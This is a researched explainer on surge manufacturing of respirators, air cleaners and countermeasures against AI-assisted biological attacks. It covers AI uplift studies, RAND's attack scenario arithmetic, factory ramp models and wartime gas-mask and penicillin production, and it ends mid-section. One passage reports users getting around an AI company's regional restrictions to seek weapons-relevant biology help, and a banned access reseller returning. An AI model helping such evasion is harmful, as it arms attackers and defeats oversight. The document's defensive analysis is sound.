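# Surge manufacturing for defense against AI-assisted biological attacks

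## The threat and the three kinds of protection

Surge manufacturing means raising the output of a product far above its normal level in an emergency. Governments have relied on it for weapons in wartime and for masks and vaccines in pandemics. They would need it again after a biological attack, the deliberate release of a pathogen (a disease-causing organism) or toxin. The goods that keep people from catching or dying of a contagious disease sell in modest amounts in an ordinary year, and no country stores enough of them to supply its population through a severe epidemic.

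The Soviet Union's Biopreparat program employed tens of thousands of scientists and ran for two decades after the 1972 treaty that banned biological weapons, as Scharfman and Strahle recount in *Biosecurity Strategy* (2026). According to CNAS (2024), a Washington research group, lone attackers, terrorists and apocalyptic sects have also pursued such weapons, but with limited success, because they are hard to build and use. The worry in 2026 is that AI removes part of that difficulty.

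### How AI could lower the barriers

In *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard report, Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026) argue that several developments together put capabilities that once belonged to state programs within reach of new actors: AI that supplies biological knowledge, AI that designs biological molecules, falling prices for reading and writing DNA, and laboratory automation.

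Two kinds of AI matter here. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, can explain, plan and troubleshoot. The Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) says they can give meaningful technical guidance across the whole process of engineering a pathogen. Biological design tools learn from genetic and protein data and propose new molecules. In August 2026, *Science* published a study in which AI designed 16 complete genomes of viruses that infect bacteria, according to International Business Times UK's *AI Creates 16 Brand-New Viral Genomes Never Seen in Nature* (2026). Kaelber's *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (2026) reports that, for one common design task, about one computer-designed protein in a thousand worked in 2022 and about half did in 2025. A year of one person's work was not enough for real progress at the 2022 rate, but a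 small team can now make progress at low cost. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the AI companies' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, adds that combining the two kinds of AI may create capabilities that tests of each alone would miss.

Evidence that people seek such help is newer. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published in September 2026 by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, describes five cases of users who got around the company's regional restrictions and sought help with research that could support biological weapons. Some of the work concerned changes that might make viruses more dangerous, and some concerned toxins. The users were working scientists, several of them with state or military connections. Anthropic does not assert that they meant harm or treat the cases as a sign of imminent threats. According to The New York Times' *Anthropic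 says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, the same experiments can serve a vaccine program or a weapons program, and the company could not tell which it was looking at. A review of 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

Two details of the disclosure are more worrying than the cases themselves. After Anthropic banned one service that resold access to Claude, the operator returned within days. Anthropic was also confident that its 2025 models could not meaningfully help a skilled person do dangerous biology, but it can no longer give that assurance for its current models. All of this concerns trained people, so it doesn't show how much AI helps a beginner.

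### How large is the effect?

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public experiment on beginners, which found no clear benefit from AI. The researchers gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks in an equipped laboratory to attempt a set of tasks that together stand in for making a virus. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading language models of mid-2025 with the safety filters off. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group tended to get further through the intermediate steps. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74, a slight hindrance, to 2.62. The trial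 therefore makes a very large benefit from those models unlikely, but its results are consistent with either a moderate benefit or none.

Those models are also well out of date. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reviewed the participants' conversations with the AI and found that the models had often given wrong advice, of a kind that 2026 models no longer give. Some of what had looked like poor lab technique was therefore the result of bad advice. On one task, about half of the AI-assisted participants who got as far as requesting materials began lab work with a plan that could not have worked.

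Experts still disagree about how much hands-on skill matters. Many who doubt the threat regard tacit knowledge, the know-how that comes from practice and is hard to write down, as the main barrier. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) responds that the term covers very different things. Basic laboratory skills take weeks or months to learn, while the judgment to diagnose an unfamiliar failure takes years, and the paper argues that the simplest routes to harm need only the basic skills. AI does not yet supply the judgment reliably. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records of 20 real laboratory decisions and asked for the next step, and the best agents met about 41% of the criteria. Their responses to one-sentence hints showed that the models had the relevant knowledge but had failed to apply it, which suggests that better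 training might fix the weakness fairly soon.

There are also physical limits. Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, points out that a model that can write a protocol still cannot supply DNA, equipment or a laboratory. The American Society for Virology's *Artificial Intelligence and Virology* describes AI as a way to speed up selected analytic tasks, with no prospect of replacing expertise. Claus Wilke and David Bellamy, who both have first-hand knowledge of AI and virus design, are more dismissive. Kaelber criticizes them for this but also rejects the idea of an AI-invented supervirus, arguing that AI already helps moderately skilled people change existing viruses but cannot invent new ones from nothing or remove the need for materials. RAND, a US research organization, takes a similar view. Its lead author on the subject, Steph Guerra, said in Owens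 (2026), *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed". Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, urges governments to build layered defenses before those thresholds are crossed.

The middle position fits the evidence best. AI has probably increased the number of people who could attempt an attack, more among those with some training than among beginners, but nobody has measured by how much. That uncertainty matters a great deal for regulating AI but less for manufacturing, because a severe natural pandemic would create demand for most of the same goods.

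### How an attack differs from a natural outbreak

A natural outbreak usually starts in one place, but an attacker could start several at once. If infections double every four days at first, an epidemic that begins with ten times as many infections is about 3.3 doublings ahead (2^3.3 ≈ 10), which gives factories about 13 fewer days to respond. Simultaneous outbreaks also weaken mutual aid, because a region that would have lent its spare masks and nurses to a neighbor needs them at home.

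The attacker also chooses the pathogen, and can pick one that existing drugs do not stop. The Soviet program worked on a strain of plague that resisted more than 15 antibiotics, according to *The Four Pillars*, an essay on biodefense strategy. Kaelber lists evading existing drugs among the changes that AI tools already make easier. Stockpiling one particular drug therefore prepares for one particular threat, and an attacker who knows what is stockpiled can plan an attack that the drug would not stop.

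It is less clear whether engineering could also produce something much worse than natural disease. Viruses tend to be very deadly or very contagious, seldom both, and the epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina argues in Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026) that this trade-off is very hard to get around. Scharfman and Strahle think that AI-assisted engineering could bypass it, and they treat the worst natural pathogens as a lower bound on the threat. They argue from how evolution searches and give no example, so their claim is best read as a reason to plan with a safety margin above past pandemics.

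An attacker may also interfere with the response. Corrupted biological data could hamper diagnosis and delay drug trials, according to an expert quoted in Autonomy Global's *The Intersection of AI and Biosciences*. The cyber cases that Anthropic disclosed alongside the biological ones suggest how quickly an attacker could act. In one, criminals using AI went from first access at a software company to bulk theft of its data within hours. In another, they broke into a single supplier and through it took data from about 200 of its customers. These intruders wanted data and ransom, but similar access to a company that makes filters or vaccines could halt its production when it is most needed.

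Even recognizing an attack may take time, since a deliberate release can look like a natural outbreak. Panjabi describes a night in 2023 when bird flu had infected a father and killed his daughter in a Cambodian village. If the virus had begun to spread between people, the US government would have had to commit billions of dollars to vaccines and treatments within days. Panjabi's team had agreed beforehand to act if they saw sustained person-to-person spread, and they held off when hospital data did not show it. Manufacturers have to wait for such a decision, so each week the government takes to decide delays production by a week.

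### Respirators, environmental controls and medical countermeasures

The most direct protection is a respirator, a mask that seals against the face and filters the air the wearer breathes in. The N95 is disposable and must filter at least 95% of very small particles in US tests. An elastomeric respirator is a reusable rubber or silicone mask with replaceable filters. Some masks also provide source control, which means they filter the air an infected person breathes out.

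Environmental controls clean the air or surfaces of a whole room, so everyone in it benefits without wearing anything. They include ventilation, air filters, disinfectant vapors and ultraviolet light. One band of ultraviolet light, far-UVC (about 200 to 235 nanometers), is used to disinfect air while people are present. Environmental controls are appealing in an emergency partly because masks may run out. *Developing contingency plans to protect vital sectors in extreme pandemics* (2025) concludes that there would be far too little quickly available protective equipment for vital workers, the people who must work in person to keep food, water, power, health care and similar services running. The paper proposes rapidly adding ultraviolet light, filtration and ventilation to their workplaces.

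Medical countermeasures are vaccines, drugs, antibodies and tests. They target the disease itself, and a good vaccine still protects people when they take off their masks to eat.

These classes of goods differ in whether factories can make them before the pathogen is known. A filter stops a particle because of its size and motion, whatever organism the particle carries. Ultraviolet light damages the genetic material that every pathogen depends on, though some organisms withstand more of it than others. Factories can therefore make respirators, filters and lamps before anyone has identified the disease. These goods are useful if the disease spreads through the air, but masks would do little against one carried by food or mosquitoes. A vaccine or an antibody usually has a specific target, so scientists must identify the pathogen, then design and test the product, before mass production can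 begin. AI may shorten the design step, but the testing and production remain. Broad-spectrum drugs are a partial exception. They work against many pathogens, so a country can make and store them in advance, but the attacker may choose a pathogen that they do not work against.

### Lead time, ramp, standby capacity and stockpile

A factory that can start on a product at once may still deliver it too late. Suppose a storm cuts off a town's bread deliveries. The town needs 2,000 loaves a day, and its one bakery makes 200. The owner decides to expand but must find flour, ovens and staff, so the first extra loaves take five days to arrive. Those five days are the lead time, the time from a decision or order to the first usable delivery. From the sixth day, output grows by 300 loaves a day until it reaches 2,000 on the eleventh. The climb from first delivery to peak output is the ramp, and the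 whole tenfold increase is the surge.

The bakery has done remarkably well, but the town has still gone short by 13,500 loaves, nearly as many as it needs in a week. Two thirds of the shortfall built up during the lead time, before the bakery produced any extra loaves.

The town could have prepared in two ways. It could have kept 13,500 loaves in freezers. This is a stockpile, a supply of finished goods stored before an emergency. Or it could have paid the bakery to maintain spare ovens, keep flour in the cellar and have retired bakers on call. This is standby capacity, meaning factory space, machines and staff kept ready or reserved by contract. If standby capacity cut the lead time from five days to one, the shortfall would drop to 6,300 loaves, and a freezer less than half the size would cover it. Both options cost money even in years without a storm.

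The same calculation shows how quickly American masks could run out. In 2022 the US government's Strategic National Stockpile held about 540 million N95s, and the country has some 50 million essential workers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Protecting U.S. Critical Infrastructure with Resilience Caches of Reusable Respirators* calculates that this is barely ten days' supply at one mask per worker per day. Domestic production would still need time to increase. The bakery example also understates the problem, because the town's demand stayed at 2,000 loaves, whereas an epidemic keeps growing while factories get ready, and a mask is much less useful if it arrives after its wearer has caught the disease.

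A country can wait until after an attack to make protective goods only if the lead time and production ramp-up are short compared with the epidemic's doubling time, or if a stockpile covers the wait. Otherwise, it must already have the goods when the attack comes. This is true even of a design that works against any airborne pathogen. Governments can use money and law to change which goods can be made in time. The US Defense Production Act of 1950, for example, lets the federal government put its own orders first and pay for new capacity, but an order placed after the attack still has to wait for production equipment such as ovens.

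## How much is needed, and by when

*Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense*, a RAND report (Patel, Milton and colleagues, 2025), gives rough estimates of how much equipment the United States would need, and by when, to keep running through three hypothetical severe attacks. In the "silent" scenario, a pathogen spreads long before anyone shows symptoms. In the "saturating" scenario, it multiplies in the environment. The "fast" scenario is the most relevant to manufacturing. In it, doctors notice a new airborne disease quickly, but it spreads from person to person faster than anyone can make a vaccine.

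The scenario combines a nearly worst-case pathogen with a nearly best-case response. Everyone who catches the disease dies, but the authorities recognize the threat at the first death and act at once. The public stays at home and meets nobody from outside the household, while vital workers wear protective equipment in every workplace and miss work only through illness or death. The aim is to keep at least half of the vital workers uninfected until a vaccine arrives. Patel and colleagues call this threshold arbitrary because nobody knows how many absences the power grid or the food supply could withstand. They also assume that a vaccine reaches the whole population 130 days after detection, which would require meeting the 100 Days Mission, an ambitious goal for vaccine development.

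### The deadline

If the number of infections doubles at a steady rate, the time it takes to reach a given size depends only on the doubling time and on the ratio of the final size to the initial one:

t = doubling time × log2(final share / initial share)

The logarithm is the number of doublings. Patel and colleagues use a doubling time of 3.43 days, an estimate for the Chinese province of Hubei after Wuhan went into lockdown in January 2020. They start with one infected worker in a vital workforce of 16 million. For the infected share to reach one half, it must grow by a factor of 8 million, which is about 22.9 doublings and takes 79 days.

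Most of the damage would come shortly before the deadline. By day 51, four weeks before the deadline, about 28,000 vital workers would have caught the disease, fewer than one in 500. A week before the deadline, about 12% would have caught it. A government that waits to place orders until its workforce is visibly harmed will therefore have used up most of its time.

The vaccine would come at least 51 days too late. The actual delay would be somewhat longer, because the 130 days are counted from the first death and the 79 days from the first infection. The epidemic's doubling time would have to be about 5.7 days for it to reach half the workforce only on day 130.

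If an attack begins with 1,000 infected workers, the ratio falls from 8 million to 8,000. That is about 13 doublings, ten fewer than before, so the deadline comes 34 days earlier, on day 44.

Both results count only infections among vital workers. If an attacker infected 1,000 Americans at random, about 47 would be vital workers, and the same formula would give 60 days. The 44-day figure therefore applies to either a larger attack or one aimed at places where vital workers gather.

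### How much protection a worker needs

The next step is to work out how good the equipment has to be. Patel and colleagues adapt the Wells-Riley model, a common way to estimate the risk of airborne infection indoors. It treats the air in a room as evenly mixed and follows n, the number of live pathogens floating in it. Infected people add to n and air cleaning reduces it:

change in n per hour = k × r / G − λ × n

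Here k is the number of infected people in the room and r is the number of pathogens each breathes out per hour. G is the outward protection factor of their respirators, the factor by which they reduce the pathogens escaping into the room. The clearance rate λ combines ventilation, filtration, disinfection and natural decay, and is measured in equivalent air changes per hour. If nobody adds more pathogens, one air change per hour removes about 63% of them in an hour, and three air changes remove about 95%.

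After a while additions and removals balance, and n settles at k × r / (G × λ). Dividing by the room's volume V gives the concentration. A worker who breathes b cubic meters of this air per hour for t hours, through a respirator with inward protection factor F (the concentration outside it divided by the concentration inside), inhales a dose of

(k / V) × r × b × t / (F × G × λ)

This has to stay at or below x, the number of pathogens that causes an infection. Rearranging gives the requirement:

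F × G × λ ≥ (k / V) × r × b × t / x

Everything on the left is something that manufacturers can supply, while the right side describes the pathogen and the job.

Patel and colleagues model an imagined pathogen that combines extreme traits of three real ones. They assume that an infected person breathes out 10,000 live units an hour, somewhat more than the 95th percentile for measles patients. A single unit is enough to infect someone, as is thought to be true of the bacterium that causes Q fever. The pathogen also never decays on its own, an assumption they base on anthrax spores, which can survive for years in the environment.

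For the job, they take an emergency responder who spends 100 hours of the outbreak in cramped spaces, with one infectious person per 10 cubic meters. At a breathing rate of 1 cubic meter an hour, (k / V) × b × t is 0.1 × 1 × 100 = 10. A hospital worker who spends 1,000 hours in rooms with one infectious person per 100 cubic meters has the same exposure. Multiplying 10 by the 10,000 units an hour, and dividing by an infectious dose of one, gives the requirement:

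inward factor × outward factor × air clearance ≥ 100,000 per hour

Some elastomeric half-masks have averaged an inward factor of about 200 in simulated work. Patel and colleagues assume that the same design without an exhalation valve would have the same outward factor. Multiplying the two factors gives 40,000, so the room would need 100,000 / 40,000 = 2.5 air changes per hour, a modest amount.

The result depends heavily on those two factors. US regulators assign half-masks a protection factor of only 10, a cautious figure meant to approximate what a wearer at the 5th percentile would get. With 10 in each direction, the respirators contribute a combined factor of 100, and the room would need 1,000 air changes per hour, or its whole volume in clean air every 3.6 seconds, which no ordinary workplace could supply. Source control, meaning the filtering of exhaled air, counts as much in this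 calculation as protection of the wearer. If the masks kept their inward factor of 200 but let exhaled air out unfiltered, the room would still need 500 air changes per hour.

Time spent without a respirator matters almost as much as fit. Patel and colleagues assume that nobody takes one off indoors. If everyone instead does so for 1% of the time, about five minutes in an eight-hour shift, the average inward factor drops from 200 to about 67, because most of the dose now comes from those five minutes. If the outward factor drops equally, the room needs about 22 air changes per hour. If respirators are off for 5% of the time, it needs about 300. A plan for vital workplaces therefore also has to specify where people eat, because clean air can make up for brief lapses but not for lunch at a shared table.

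The threshold also allows a worker in one of these high-risk jobs to inhale an average of one infectious dose over the outbreak. If doses arrive at random, about 63% of such workers would inhale at least one. Most vital workers have less exposure than an ambulance crew, so the workforce as a whole could still stay below the 50% limit. But holding infections in the riskiest jobs to 10% would require almost ten times as much combined protection.

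Patel and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not reconcile the room calculation with the doubling time. A pathogen as contagious indoors as the room calculation assumes would probably spread faster than COVID-19 did in Hubei under lockdown, so the deadline and the protection requirement apply to two different diseases. The 100,000 figure is best treated not as a forecast but as a design target with a safety margin, useful for comparing equipment.

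### What factories would have to deliver

Vital workers would need 16 million reusable respirators with filtered exhalation, one for each worker. The RAND plan also calls for about 10 million portable air cleaners, but respirators are enough to show how the deadline affects production.

A simple model needs three numbers: a lead time of L days, a ramp of R days and a peak output of P respirators a day. Output climbs in a straight line during the ramp. On day T, while the ramp is still under way, daily output is P × (T − L) / R. Total output so far is the area of a triangle with that height and a base of T − L days:

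total by day T = P × (T − L)² / (2R)

Once the ramp is over, the total is P × (T − L − R/2).

This example assumes a lead time of 30 days and a ramp of 60 days. These values are illustrative, and the real ones differ by product and by how well a manufacturer has prepared. For comparison, raising the supply of single-use masks in an emergency can take months, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025). The example also assumes, optimistically, that the government places its order on the day of the first infection.

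With a deadline of day 79, the factories have 49 days of production, and the formula gives 49² / 120, or about 20 days' worth of peak output. Making 16 million respirators then requires a peak of about 0.8 million a day. With a deadline of day 44, the factories have only 14 days of production, equal to about 1.6 days' worth of peak output, so the required peak is about 10 million a day. Bringing the deadline forward by 35 days raises the required peak about twelvefold because total output during a ramp grows with the square of production time.

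*Developing contingency plans to protect vital sectors in extreme pandemics* estimates that US manufacturers and retailers hold about 650,000 suitable elastomeric respirators, assuming they keep 30 to 80 days of stock. That implies normal sales of very roughly 8,000 to 22,000 a day. A peak of 0.8 million a day would be about 40 to 100 times that, and a peak of 10 million at least 450 times. Factories have sometimes reached large multiples of their normal output, but hardly on a schedule this short.

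The lead time takes up most of the 44 days, so shortening it helps more than ramping up production faster afterward. Cutting the lead time from 30 days to 20 would lower the required peak output from 10 million a day to about 3.3 million. Halving the ramp from 60 days to 30 would lower it only to about 4.9 million, even though that saves three times as many days.

Detecting the outbreak two weeks late roughly doubles the required peak, to 1.6 million a day, if there is one first infection. With 1,000 first infections, the same delay makes the task impossible. About 17,000 workers would have caught the disease by the time of the order, and the first new respirator would arrive on day 44, the deadline. Distribution also takes time. Patel and colleagues allow a week to get equipment to workplaces in the silent scenario, and taking a week off the deadline would raise the required peak to about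 39 million a day.

The model is too pessimistic in one respect, because it keeps the deadline fixed even though respirators delivered early would slow the epidemic and push the deadline back. Who gets the first respirators therefore matters. Patel and colleagues would give them to the people who make and distribute protective equipment, since everyone else's supply depends on those workers. According to *Developing contingency plans*, protecting this small group and the energy and telecommunications workers it relies on would take about 270,000 high-grade respirators, and national stockpiles probably hold about 440,000.

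### How far the assumptions hold

The doubling time is the least certain input. RAND's figure of 3.43 days is for the weeks after the Wuhan lockdown. *Doubling Time of the COVID-19 Epidemic by Province, China* (Muniz-Rodriguez, Chowell and colleagues, 2020) estimates 2.5 days for Hubei from January 20 to February 9, 2020. At that rate, the epidemic would reach half the vital workers on day 57 instead of day 79, and the required peak would rise from 0.8 million to 2.6 million respirators a day. If the epidemic started from 1,000 infections, it would reach half the vital workers in 32 days, two days after the first delivery.

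The same paper cites earlier doubling-time estimates of 6.4 to 7.4 days for the same epidemic, which would put the deadline between day 147 and day 170, after the vaccine arrives. Some of the disagreement comes from the data, because testing improved in January 2020 and finding previously missed infections can make an epidemic appear to double faster than it does. Growth also varied widely by place. *Assessing Early Heterogeneity in Doubling Times of the COVID-19 Epidemic across Prefectures* found average doubling times below two days in about 17% of the Chinese prefectures it covered, which excluded Wuhan and places with one case or none. In the first weeks of an attack, officials would face a similar spread of estimates and have to place orders without knowing which was right.

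The doubling time also probably wouldn't stay constant. The 79-day result needs almost 23 doublings in a row. During the period that the prefecture study covered, reported cases doubled 15 times in Wuhan and 8 to 11 times in 19 other prefectures. *Outbreak analysis with a logistic growth model shows COVID-19 suppression dynamics* closely fitted China's case counts with an S-shaped curve, which starts out exponential and then levels off. The number of people sick in Hubei peaked 25 days after the authorities imposed restrictions. In the province's other cities, new daily cases began to fall markedly 9 to 12 days after lockdown, according to *Influence of population mobility on the novel coronavirus disease (COVID-19) epidemic*.

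The RAND scenario takes its growth rate from the start of Hubei's strict lockdown and extends it for eleven weeks, but the actual lockdown ended the growth within about four. If a real response worked as well as Hubei's, the epidemic might never infect half the vital workers. The case for planning with a constant growth rate is that the scenario's pathogen spreads much more easily than the virus of early 2020, and that vital workers have to keep meeting one another whatever the rest of the country does. Growth would also slow as fewer people were left to infect, but in the simplest S-shaped model this delays the point when half are infected by only one doubling time, or 3.4 days.

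The assumption of full compliance, by contrast, is optimistic. Patel and colleagues concede that real populations are unlikely to comply completely, though they cite China, New Zealand and Singapore as countries that came close to such strict rules during COVID-19. For uncontrolled spread they use a doubling time of 1.6 days. This estimate comes from China after it dropped its restrictions in December 2022, and changes in reporting may have distorted it. At that rate, a single infection among the vital workers would become 8 million in 37 days. (The silent scenario applies the same rate to one infection among all 340 million Americans and gives 44 days, which coincidentally matches the result for 1,000 first infections in the fast scenario.) Factories with a 30-day lead time would have only a week of production within those 37 days, when their output would be at its lowest.

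The scenario assumes that everyone infected dies. Untreated rabies and pneumonic plague come close to this, but Patel and colleagues are not confident that any pathogen could combine such lethality with the scenario's other traits. The deadline doesn't depend on the assumption, because its formula has no term for deaths. A milder disease would infect half the vital workers by the same day. Only about 3% of vital workers would have caught it more than two weeks before then, so even if everyone recovered within two weeks, nearly half the workforce could be ill at once. These workers would come back, however, so the country would have to get through a temporary shortage instead of a permanent loss.

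The scenario leaves out fear, which would keep people away from work even if the death rate were lower. *Developing contingency plans* notes that rice yields in Liberia fell by 12% during the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014 to 2016, largely because people were afraid of infection. Far fewer people caught Ebola than later caught COVID-19. Vital services could therefore start to fail well before half their workers were infected. This is another reason why early delivery of respirators would be valuable, provided that workers trusted them.

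The number of vital workers is uncertain by a factor of about four. RAND's estimate of 16 million is based on figures from the National Infrastructure Advisory Council (NIAC), a US government advisory body. In 2007 each infrastructure sector told the council how many of its workers were essential in a pandemic. NIAC (2007) reported more than 12 million in the most critical tier and nearly 17 million in all three tiers. For the RAND estimate, Patel and colleagues raised both figures by 10% to account for labor force growth and took roughly the midpoint.

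*Developing contingency plans* estimates 27 million workers, with a 90% range from 14 to 48 million. In its low case, restaurants and shops are closed, food is delivered to people's homes, and only a fifth of health care workers work on site. The high case, about 45 million, includes everyone in health care and agriculture and about two fifths of workers in industry and services. The Federation of American Scientists' estimate of 50 million is close to the number of workers that official orders classed as essential during COVID-19. The estimates differ mainly in how much of normal life would continue.

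The table applies the formulas to four of these estimates, assuming one respirator per worker, a 30-day lead time and a 60-day ramp.

| Vital workers | Source | Deadline with 1 first infection | Peak output needed per day | Deadline with 1,000 first infections | Peak output needed per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 million | NIAC, most critical tier | day 77 | 0.7 million | day 43 | 8.5 million |
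| 16 million | Patel and colleagues | day 79 | 0.8 million | day 44 | 9.8 million |
| 27 million | *Developing contingency plans* | day 81 | 1.2 million | day 47 | 11 million |
| 50 million | Federation of American Scientists | day 84 | 2.1 million | day 50 | 15 million |

The size of the workforce barely changes the deadline, because quadrupling the workforce adds only two doublings. It affects output more, but the gap between the smallest and largest workforce estimates still matters less than whether the outbreak starts with one infection or 1,000. A government can also reduce the size of this workforce by deciding in advance which services to suspend, which costs far less than building a factory.

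Existing respirators would reduce the number that factories have to make. *Developing contingency plans* estimates that the United States could quickly obtain about 7.1 million respirators of sufficient quality (range 4.2 to 12 million). Only about 1.5 million of these are in hospital, military and national stockpiles, and most of the rest belong to private companies whose employees use them. If the government could collect and redistribute all 7.1 million, factories would have to make about 9 million more for RAND's 16 million workers. The required peak would then fall to about 0.45 million a day for the 79-day deadline and 5.5 million a day for the 44-day one.

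The formula also gives the size of the stockpile needed. Factories that reach 0.8 million respirators a day on day 90 can supply all 16 million workers by day 79, but would have delivered only about 1.3 million by day 44. If every worker needed one by day 44, the other 14.7 million would have to exist before the attack, which is about twice as many as the country could now obtain.

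## How wartime factories raised output

The calculation for 16 million respirators assumed a 30-day lead time and a 60-day ramp. Judging by wartime production, the ramp looks about right for a simple product, but the lead time is far too short unless the factory already has its design, tools and parts.

### From design to full output

A manufacturer taking on a new product first has to freeze the design (stop changing it), because toolmakers cut molds and dies to the product's exact dimensions. It then needs machine tools (the machines that cut and shape parts), a building, trained workers and materials. The lead time ends when it makes its first units. During the ramp that follows, engineers find and fix defects while output climbs to a peak, limited by some machine, material or skill.

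A manufacturer can order tools, put up buildings, hire workers and obtain materials at the same time. Suppose the design takes 30 days to settle, the machine tools 120 days to arrive, the building 90 days, hiring and training 40, and materials 60. These steps take 340 days if done one after another. If the manufacturer starts the last four together on day 30, it can make its first units on day 150. Getting the tools a month early would then bring production forward by a month, but finishing the building early would not, because the tools take longest.

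The overlap works only if the design doesn't change. American tank factories in World War II often needed several months to retool for a new model, which reduced output, according to *Industrial Mobilization* (Cancian, Saxton and colleagues, 2020). Aircraft took roughly two years to go from design to quantity production. By mid-1940, American manufacturers had built only 4 of the 19 major airplane models that the country would use in the war.

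A government can skip the design stage by ordering something that a factory already makes. When the United States entered World War I in 1917, output of the army's standard Springfield rifle reached only 1,000 a day. Several American factories were just finishing British orders for a different rifle, the Enfield, so the army had them adapt it to American ammunition. By the end of the war, factories had made nearly 2.3 million of the new Enfields and 900,000 Springfields. In 2007, the Pentagon similarly used existing foreign designs for armored vehicles it needed quickly in Iraq and Afghanistan (McGinn and Cassidy, 2024, *Mobilizing the Defense Industrial Base in the Event of Major Conflict*). A government short of respirators would do better to order models already in production than to wait for a superior one.

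### Gas masks for British civilians

The closest wartime parallel to an emergency respirator order is Britain's program to give its civilians gas masks. On April 8, 1936, the government told Parliament it would stockpile enough masks to issue them free to everyone in areas exposed to air attack (Hansard, 1936). Its experts were still settling the final design. A minister did not announce until November 20 that the design was settled and mass production was about to begin (Hansard, 1936).

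In the meantime, suppliers had produced large stocks of components, according to Hansard's *Air Raid Precautions*. Britain had little need to import them, since domestic firms made every manufactured part of the army's own masks, according to the war secretary (Hansard, 1936). *England Preparing Against Air Raids* (1937) reports that the government, rather than build a factory, took over a Blackburn cotton mill that had been idle for three years, replaced the looms with new machinery, and hired unemployed local weavers.

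The factory opened on January 12, 1937, according to Auckland Star's *Gas Masks for All* (1937), nine months after the announcement. It was soon making 150,000 masks a week, with a target of 500,000. Later totals show roughly when it reached that target. Britain had 9 million masks by June 19, 1937, according to Hansard (1937), and 30 million by early April 1938, according to *Gas-Masks for Britons* (1938), an average increase of about 507,000 a week. If output rose in a straight line from the opening day to 500,000 a week, the June total implies that the rise took about nine weeks. If large-scale assembly had already started in mid-December, as the government had forecast, the rise took about four months.

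At these rates, Britain would have made its 16-millionth mask in late September 1937, more than 17 months after the announcement. RAND's fast scenario requires that many by day 79, but the Blackburn factory did not open until day 279.

Britain wasn't making masks as fast as it could, however. In early 1937 the factory employed 360 people on a single shift, and managers expected to need at least 450 at full output. At that productivity, making the 0.8 million respirators a day that RAND's scenario requires would take about 11 such factories and 5,000 assembly workers, very few for a large country. Factory space was also cheap. Ashburton Guardian's *The Next War* (1936) reports a budget of £57,000 to buy and adapt two existing factories. At two shillings each, 570,000 masks would cost the same amount, and that is little more than a week's output.

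Getting enough parts would have been the harder problem. The government placed separate contracts for facepieces, rubber bands, inlet valves, charcoal and the components of the metal container, according to Hansard (1938). Multiplying mask output by 11 would have required each of those suppliers to increase its output by the same factor, and a shortage of any one part would have limited the number of finished masks.

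The masks' first real test came in September 1938, when a German threat to Czechoslovakia brought Europe close to war. People lined up across Britain for fittings on what became known as Gas Mask Sunday, as Grayzel's *The Age of the Gas Mask* (2022) recounts. Britain had made about 40 million masks by early October, still too few for everyone, according to Hansard (1938). Some cities also had the wrong sizes. Liverpool had 127,320 too many large masks and 84,093 too few small ones, because it had not reported the sizes it needed and officials had estimated them from fittings elsewhere. Factories were making about 400,000 small masks a week, enough to cover Liverpool's shortfall in a day and a half, but people needed the masks that week.

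Small children waited longest because their masks needed separate designs. In January 1938 an official said that a device for babies would soon go into mass production (Ashburton Guardian, *Anti-Gas Device*, 1938). In May 1939 the government was still hoping to start sending it to local authorities that July (Hansard, 1939). By mid-June the government had issued no masks for children aged two to five either (Hansard, 1939). A country that plans to protect its whole population has to design several products, and a large production total for the first can hide how far behind the others are.

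### Penicillin

Penicillin existed, but nobody knew how to make much of it. In February 1941 doctors in Oxford gave the drug to a policeman with a severe infection. He improved within days but died when the supply ran out, according to the American Chemical Society's *Discovery and Development of Penicillin*. That summer two of the Oxford scientists, Howard Florey and Norman Heatley, went to the United States to look for manufacturers. At the decisive meeting, in New York in December 1941, ten days after the attack on Pearl Harbor, the heads of four drug companies heard that a government laboratory had greatly improved the yield. By March 1942 there was enough American penicillin to treat one patient, and by June enough for ten more.

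At first the penicillin mold grew only on the surface of a liquid, so producers had to fill and tend thousands of flasks or milk bottles every day, according to MIT Technology Review. In deep-tank fermentation, the mold grows throughout a large tank of stirred and aerated liquid, so a producer can expand by adding tank volume instead of bottles. The Oxford mold made only traces of penicillin in deep tanks. The government laboratory in Peoria, Illinois, searched for a better strain and eventually found its most productive one on a cantaloupe from a local market. Researchers elsewhere used X-rays and ultraviolet light to produce mutants that yielded even more.

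The laboratory had already raised penicillin yields tenfold by feeding the mold corn-steep liquor, a by-product of corn milling. But bubbling air through this liquor in a tank made it foam badly, so chemists at the drug company Squibb had to find an additive to stop the foaming. Producers also needed new cooling and mixing systems, and purification could destroy two thirds of the penicillin. Engineers could solve many of these problems only by running the process at a larger scale and seeing what went wrong.

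Pfizer took the biggest risk in early 1943, when it bought an old ice factory in Brooklyn for deep-tank penicillin production even though a rival might still have found a cheaper method. New equipment was scarce in wartime, so Pfizer's works superintendent searched the surrounding states for second-hand boilers and elevators, according to The Chemical Engineer's *Pfizer's Penicillin Pioneers*. The company had a head start because it had used a mold to make citric acid since 1919, according to *Antibiotic Resistance and the Biology of History*. The ice factory's refrigeration equipment was also useful, but the conversion still took about a year.

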